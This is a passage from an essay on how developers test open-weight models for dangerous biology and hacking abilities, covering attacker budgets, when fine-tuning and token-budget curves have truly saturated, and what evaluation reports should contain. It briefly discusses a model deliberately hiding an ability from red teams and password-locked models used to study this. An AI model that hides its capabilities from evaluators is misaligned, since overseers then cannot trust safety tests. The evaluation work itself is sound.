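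Some of the data was probably beyond a novice's ability to assemble, which Wallace and colleagues say helps them estimate an upper limit for novices. That seems right, provided nobody publishes better data later. But a funded group that has recruited a good virologist might be able to make better data than this. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no examples of real-world hacking with previously unknown flaws, used simple supporting software, and didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training.

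The comparison with other open-weight models underestimates what those models could do, because the team didn't fine-tune them or give them the same tools. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so the bias works against the claim that the release added little. The comparison doesn't show how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms. For that, the study relies on o3, using a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, for the biology comparison. The fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, which had no comparable specialized training. That is reassuring as long as OpenAI was right to place o3 below its "High" level.

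Small marginal risks can also add up. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring the whole field to a dangerous level.

The study is decent evidence about novices and most skilled individuals as of August 2025, weaker evidence about a funded group with its own specialists, and almost no evidence about states. Even so, most developers have offered much less. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss with published adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release, although Thinking Machines Lab's study of its Inkling models is another example. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 open-weight model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices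 they propose, and most met none.

### Elicitation that bounds human adversaries

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for testing that relies on the evaluators being at least as good as the attackers. The developer replaces the untrusted person with a "bounding adversary", a red team at least as dangerous as that person, and sees how far it gets. The essay separates this from generalization-bounding elicitation, which sets an upper bound on what the model itself might do if some input in real use unlocked a behavior it hadn't shown in tests. The two use the same techniques, but a developer can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, a red team may be far more capable than any likely terrorist and still miss an ability that the model is deliberately hiding.

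Redwood Research considers the human side fairly simple to judge, because it only requires comparing labor and skills. Its example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which has more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably more skill per person.

The red team's results bound what an attacker could achieve if the team has at least as much of every input as the attacker and uses it about as well. A developer who meets this condition doesn't have to know which input limits the attacker. If the red team has less of even one input, the developer has to show that this input isn't the limiting one. For example, the results of a hundred machine-learning contractors with no virologist would bound what a lone programmer could do, but perhaps not what a single disgruntled laboratory scientist could do.

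Time needs a separate check, because red teams work to a deadline. A hundred people working 40 hours a week for four weeks put in 16,000 hours, which would take one full-time attacker about eight years. But a thousand hobbyists who each spend 20 hours on a popular model put in 20,000 hours and share what they find. Redwood Research accepts that no red team outclasses the whole open-source community, but argues that the red team can read the same published methods as a lone terrorist and so stays ahead of that person.

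That answer works only if the developer keeps testing and can act on the results. Redwood Research suggests either forecasting improvements or monitoring them by repeating the tests as methods advance. Monitoring depends on the model staying on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it. After an open-weight release, a repeated test can show that the model has become dangerous, but the developer can't take it back, so the argument has to rest on the forecast alone.

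### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code makes a version of human-bounding elicitation a commitment. Under Appendix 3.2 of its safety chapter (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu), companies have to match the elicitation ability of the relevant misuse actors, as well as the tools and software with which people will probably use the model. They also have to use at least state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk that their tests miss a capability or that the model deceives them.

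The appendix sets no number of examples, FLOPs, dollars or hours. The company writes the risk scenarios, so it also largely decides which attackers' resources its tests have to match. A company whose scenarios feature only novices can meet the requirement with much less work than one whose scenarios include a funded group. Zhang's proposal would help here, since a regulator could compare the tests with a written profile of the attacker.

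Another appendix describes suitable qualifications for evaluators, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, and requires adequate compute, staff and engineering support. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. For a team of five, that is about 800 hours of work, which is more than most lone attackers would put in but which a funded group could easily manage.

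The code also accounts for some of the uncertainty about later attackers. Companies must leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and capability gains after the assessment. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must describe how they elicited the model and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if, for example, further training or new tools materially change what the model can do. If the risk stops being acceptable, the listed measures include withdrawing or recalling the model, which doesn't work for open weights.

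The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to a limited number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Outsiders can't easily check the matching requirement from public reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies reported about their elicitation with the appendix. One entry mentions flexible token limits in hacking tests, but a reader would also need to know the attacker's budget to judge whether the company did enough.

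### Budgets that grow after release

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) stresses that a developer fixes the defense on the day of release, and the attacker chooses the training budget afterwards. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) described how research lets people do more with a given budget, by making fine-tuning cheaper and by making the cost easier to share. Sharing can matter more than a lower total cost. If a good dataset costs $100,000 to build and 1,000 people split the cost, each pays $100, and if somebody posts it online, everyone else pays nothing.

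Falling compute prices and better post-training methods, which earlier sections covered, add to this. But the inputs don't all grow at the same speed, and growth in one doesn't help an attacker who is limited by another. Suppose a project needs $8,000 of computing and 100 hours of specialist work, and an attacker has $1,000 and 10 specialist hours. If computing costs halve every year, the attacker can afford the computing after three years but still can't do the project. If somebody then publishes a dataset that cuts the specialist work to 5 hours, the project immediately becomes feasible. A forecast based on compute prices would have wrongly predicted that the project would become feasible after three years, and would have missed the effect of the dataset.

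Over a long period, the input that grows most slowly tends to become the limiting one. For computer attacks, it is hard to name an input that AI agents won't eventually supply. For biological attacks, the limiting inputs are most likely to be practical laboratory skill and materials. RAND's Steph Guerra points out that getting information from a model is one small step, and that an attacker would still have to obtain materials and then build and test the biological agent. But RAND (2026), in announcing a report that Guerra led, warns that AI is lowering technical and operational barriers for most actors, and that a well-funded group or a state can work around many of the restrictions that would stop an individual.

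Attackers can also switch models. Hadley reports in CTC Sentinel that Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. In a British and American government test, the hosted version completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. A year earlier, gpt-oss had solved none of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The networks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but few attackers would now spend a seven-figure budget on making gpt-oss better at hacking when a stronger model is free to download.

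The developer of the newest and strongest open-weight model can't expect attackers to move to another model, because theirs is the one attackers will switch to. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models set their pre-release warning levels more conservatively than developers of closed ones. On the curve, this means using the budget an attacker would have in the last year the model is likely to be worth modifying. Each input needs its own estimate, because a single multiplier would hide which input is about to stop limiting attackers.

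## When does a flat curve show that elicitation has saturated?

A few years after release, an attacker's budget may be far larger than any budget the developer tested. The developer can still make an inability argument if the curve has saturated, meaning that more effort no longer raises the score appreciably. But a curve measures the effect of increasing only one input. It can be flat in optimizer steps while new data, a better algorithm or another week of expert work would still raise the score.

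### Plateaus that ended

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 attempts at each problem. Its mathematics scores stayed flat and then fell when training continued with 16 attempts per problem, but started rising again with 512. They conclude that the apparent limits of this kind of training are sometimes artifacts of the algorithm.

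Probability explains part of the recovery. The training method discards any problem on which all attempts succeed or all fail, because it learns by contrasting good answers with bad ones. If a model solves a hard problem once in 200 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 8 percent with 16 attempts and 92 percent with 512. With 16 attempts, the model therefore rarely learns from the problem, even though it is in the dataset.

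A step with 512 attempts per problem also uses much more compute than a step with 16, so plotting against steps makes the second stage look better than plotting against compute would. Extra compute doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement, though, since Liu and colleagues report that the larger number of attempts was also more efficient over the same training time.

Some ceilings depend on details that cost almost nothing to change. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and described its success rate R after compute C as

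R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (M/C)^k]

R₀ is the starting rate, A the ceiling, M the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and k the steepness of the rise. When the team computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. An evaluator who didn't know of this fix could have fitted the curve very well, predicted a ceiling of 0.52 at any budget, and been 9 percentage points too low.

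Such fits can be very accurate within one recipe. For their best recipe, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. They also found that many popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling, while others, such as the choice of loss function, changed the ceiling.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

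Whether a curve looks flat also depends on whether the evaluator uses a linear or logarithmic effort axis. Equal distances represent equal increases in effort on a linear axis and equal multiples of effort on a logarithmic one.

Suppose a score rises by 5 points every time the dataset doubles, from 40 at 1,000 examples to 55 at 8,000. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis it flattens, because the first 5 points took 1,000 additional examples and the last 5 took 4,000. A reader might mistake the flattening for saturation, although the next doubling would add another 5 points.

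A logarithmic axis can mislead in the other direction. If a score rises by 1 point per 1,000 examples, it gains only 0.9 points between 100 and 1,000 examples, then 9 points between 1,000 and 10,000. A developer who stopped at 1,000 would see a nearly flat line and miss the 9-point gain.

Wallace and colleagues drew their biology curve for gpt-oss on a linear axis of steps, so a bend in that curve wouldn't be enough to show saturation. A logarithmic axis is usually more useful for budgets, because attackers' budgets differ by factors of 10 or 100 and a developer needs to know how much capability each such increase adds.

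### Gain per doubling

A simple way to make "flat" precise is to report how many points each doubling of effort adds. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions with short answers and gets these scores:

| Examples | Score | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | |
| 2,000 | 44 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 46 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 47 | 1 |

If every doubling adds half as much as the one before, the remaining gains are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1, so the score approaches 48 and never passes it. The formula 48 − 8,000/n, where n is the number of examples, fits all four points exactly. If T, the score that would cause concern, is 50, the model appears safe however much data an attacker collects.

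Even if gains do shrink by a constant ratio, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the scores. If the last score had been 47.5 instead of 47, the gains would have been 4, 2 and 1.5. If later gains then kept shrinking by a quarter each time, the limit would be 52, which is above T. Half a point is well within the noise of most tests. On a test with 400 questions, a score of 47 percent has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points if their errors are independent. The last gain of 1 point would therefore have a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 points.

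Reducing that standard error to half a point would take about 20,000 questions. Giving every version of the model the same questions helps, because some of the error cancels out. The evaluator should also repeat the training with different samples of the data, since two runs of the same size rarely get exactly the same score.

Suppose the developer tries a second recipe, in which every example explains the reasoning behind its answer. The scores are 51, 55, 57 and 58. The gains are again 4, 2 and 1, and the limit is 59. A thousand of these examples are enough to take the model past T.

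The developer's arithmetic was right both times, but 48 was the limit for short answers, not for the model. The developer could not have detected the mistake from the first curve, because the gains per doubling are the same in both recipes.

### The envelope over recipes

Instead of extrapolating one recipe, the developer can plot the upper envelope, which is the best score that any recipe the team tried has reached at each budget:

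E(B) = the highest score of any recipe tried so far with cost(r) ≤ B

E(B) can never exceed S(B), the best score any recipe can reach within the budget. Adding a new recipe can raise E(B) but never lower it. E(B) also never falls as the budget grows, because an attacker can keep an earlier version of the model if training for too long damages it, as happened in the 16-attempt run by Liu and colleagues.

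Adding a third recipe to the invented example, reinforcement learning on the same number of problems, shows why the envelope needs several recipes even at large budgets:

| Examples | Short answers | Worked answers | Reinforcement learning | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 51 | 30 | 51 |
| 2,000 | 44 | 55 | 43 | 55 |
| 4,000 | 46 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
| 8,000 | 47 | 58 | 62 | 62 |

Up to 4,000 examples, the envelope seems to be approaching 59. Then reinforcement learning overtakes the worked answers, and the gain per doubling rises from 2 points to 5. A developer who had dropped reinforcement learning after its poor start would have missed this. The pattern is realistic because Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better at small compute budgets can be worse at large ones. Before dropping a recipe, an evaluator should therefore check both its score and how fast the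 score is rising.

The envelope is biased upward, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If 40 recipes were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. This bias is conservative for an inability argument, but it can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Retesting the top-scoring recipe on fresh questions corrects the bias.

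### Test-time compute

So far, effort has meant work done before the model takes the test. Evaluators also usually cap test-time compute, which the model uses during the test, by limiting the tokens, turns or hours per attempt, and this cap can flatten a curve too.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this on seven benchmarks with up to 12 models. They let models submit answers repeatedly and summarized earlier work when it grew too long for the model to read at once. They count a curve as having reached a plateau if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. The short-answer curve above would not meet this strict test, because it gained 1 point in its last doubling, or about 3.3 points per tenfold increase.

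The table shows the average gain from extending five of the benchmarks beyond their usual budgets. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Tokens per attempt | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
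| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The 1.3 points on TerminalBench look negligible, but the budget grew by only about a third. Per tenfold increase, the gain is close to the one on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. (The FrontierMath figure is rough because the team used only 12 problems.)

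The HealthBench curve, which looks like the clearest case of saturation, was flat only for longer attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same 10 million tokens among ten independent attempts, the share of conversations with at least one good answer rose from 50 to 78 percent. Somebody who can't tell which of the ten answers is good would benefit much less. A vote can't pick out a correct answer that the model gives only rarely, which may be why Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI saw no gain on a multiple-choice biology test when they had gpt-oss answer repeatedly and took the most common answer.

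Feedback matters for the same reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9 points when the models weren't told whether their answers were right, and 25 points when they were told. An attacker breaking into a computer network usually finds out at once whether something worked, but one following laboratory advice may not find out for weeks. The evaluator should give the model the feedback that the relevant attacker would get.

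### Long tasks and tight caps

A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and the resulting failures look like inability. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, doubling the time a skilled person would take on a cybersecurity or software task multiplies the tokens an agent needs by about 1.6 to 2.

One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped the test at 10 million tokens, no model would have completed the task, and the result could have been mistaken for evidence that the models were incapable of it.

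The token cap also changes estimates of how long a task the best models can handle. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cybersecurity task that the models could complete 80 percent of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14.

Newer tests require even more tokens. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) covers a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Both models succeeded in every completed run. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so a cap of 50 million tokens would have cut off at least half of its successful runs. The test had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended,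 but neither problem affects the point about caps.

Elicitation curves may not become completely flat at any budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems a target of 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, and resumed an agent's session if it stopped early. The solutions kept improving, but the gains eventually grew no faster than the logarithm of the compute.

### Cost per success

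Evaluators still have to stop somewhere, and one guide is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The security company Irregular proposed it, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* plots it against the budget per attempt. The curve falls at first because attempts with too few tokens almost never succeed, then rises because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

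In a hypothetical example, attempts limited to $2 succeed 1 percent of the time, those limited to $10 succeed 20 percent, and those limited to $50 succeed 30 percent. If every attempt uses its full limit, a success costs on average $200, $50 and $167 respectively, so the $10 limit gives the lowest cost per success.

AISI suggests using the low point to avoid overspending, and it is a good estimate of what an efficient attacker would pay for a typical task. But it isn't a safe place to stop when testing whether a model is unable to do something, because the curve averages over many tasks and some may be solvable only with long attempts. About 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's set were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Their cost per success at 10 million tokens was infinite, and an attacker with one valuable target wouldn't care that shorter attempts are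 cheaper on average.

The gain from fine-tuning can also depend on test-time compute. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 10 to 14 when each attempt may use 1 million tokens, but from 18 to 35 when it may use 50 million, because the model has learned to keep working on long tasks. An evaluator who tested only at 1 million tokens would see a nearly flat fine-tuning curve and miss most of the gain.

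A developer should therefore state both, as in "the score stays below T after up to $10,000 of fine-tuning, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts per task". The two also enter the attacker's budget differently. The attacker pays for fine-tuning once but pays for test-time compute on every attempt, so

total cost = cost of fine-tuning + number of attempts × cost per attempt

The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost more than six times as much as the $26 fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance*. The models and tasks are very different, but the comparison shows that fine-tuning can be the smaller part of the total cost.

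### What a report should contain

The table lists the main entries for a hypothetical model that scores 44 after $20,000 of elicitation. T is again 50, and the attacker has $1 million, the low end of the seven-figure budget in OpenAI's study.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Primary axis, and why | Dollars, because this attacker can buy every input |
| Other axes, for every run | Examples, passes, steps, batch size, tokens, FLOPs, expert hours |
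| Test conditions | 50 million tokens per attempt, ten attempts, feedback on success |
| Failed runs | 31 of 38, with their settings and costs |
| Gain per doubling | 1.0 point, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Distance to the attacker's budget | $20,000 to $1 million, or 5.6 doublings |

If the gain stays at 1 point per doubling, the score at $1 million will be 49.6, just below T. If the gain is at the upper end of the interval, the score will be 52.5, which is above T. The developer therefore can't claim that the model is safe at $1 million without spending more on elicitation or measuring the gain more precisely.

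The gains may be shrinking, so that the score never gets that far. A developer who argues this needs several precise points to show it, and the argument holds only for the recipes already on the envelope. Assuming a constant gain is more cautious, though it wouldn't protect against a new recipe that starts higher.

Failed runs belong in the report because they show which plateaus the team tried to escape and how. Wallace and colleagues did this fairly well by including the methods that hadn't helped. McFadyen and colleagues recommend also publishing the token budget and the rules on repeated submissions and feedback, since each changed the scores on some benchmarks.

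### Can evaluators afford it?

One objection is that testing a model along so many axes is impractical. Casper and colleagues describe exhaustive testing of tampering attacks as computationally prohibitive, because even ordinary fine-tuning can vary in learning rate, number of steps, algorithm and data. Just five inputs at four levels each give 1,024 combinations. The reinforcement-learning study by Khatri and colleagues took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. That would cost $1.2 million at $3 an hour, a price for H100s, but the study used newer chips.

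The objection applies to sweeping, which means running new experiments for every value of every input, but not to logging. A team already doing 38 runs can record ten quantities for each, mostly automatically, and anyone can then plot the results against any of them. Only expert hours need regular attention from people. Varying the token budget can also be cheap, because an evaluator can run each attempt up to the largest budget and record how many tokens it had used when it succeeded. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,550 and produce the whole curve.

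If the runs with the most examples also got the most expert time, redrawing the curve from logs can't separate the two effects. The team can instead sweep only the input that the assumed attacker is most likely to run out of, then check the others at the point where the curve goes flat. This might take five extra runs rather than 1,024: one with new data, one with a different algorithm, one with more attempts per problem, one with a larger token budget and one after another week of expert work.

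If any of the five changes clearly raises the score, the plateau came from the recipe. If none does, saturation becomes much more plausible, although two changes might still help only in combination. Greenblatt and colleagues could be more confident of saturation when 512 demonstrations did little better than 4, because they had hidden the ability themselves and knew how high the score could go. Evaluators of ordinary models can gain some of that confidence by first trying the same five changes on a password-locked model. If the changes fail to expose a false plateau there, their failure to raise the new model's score is weak evidence that its plateau is real.
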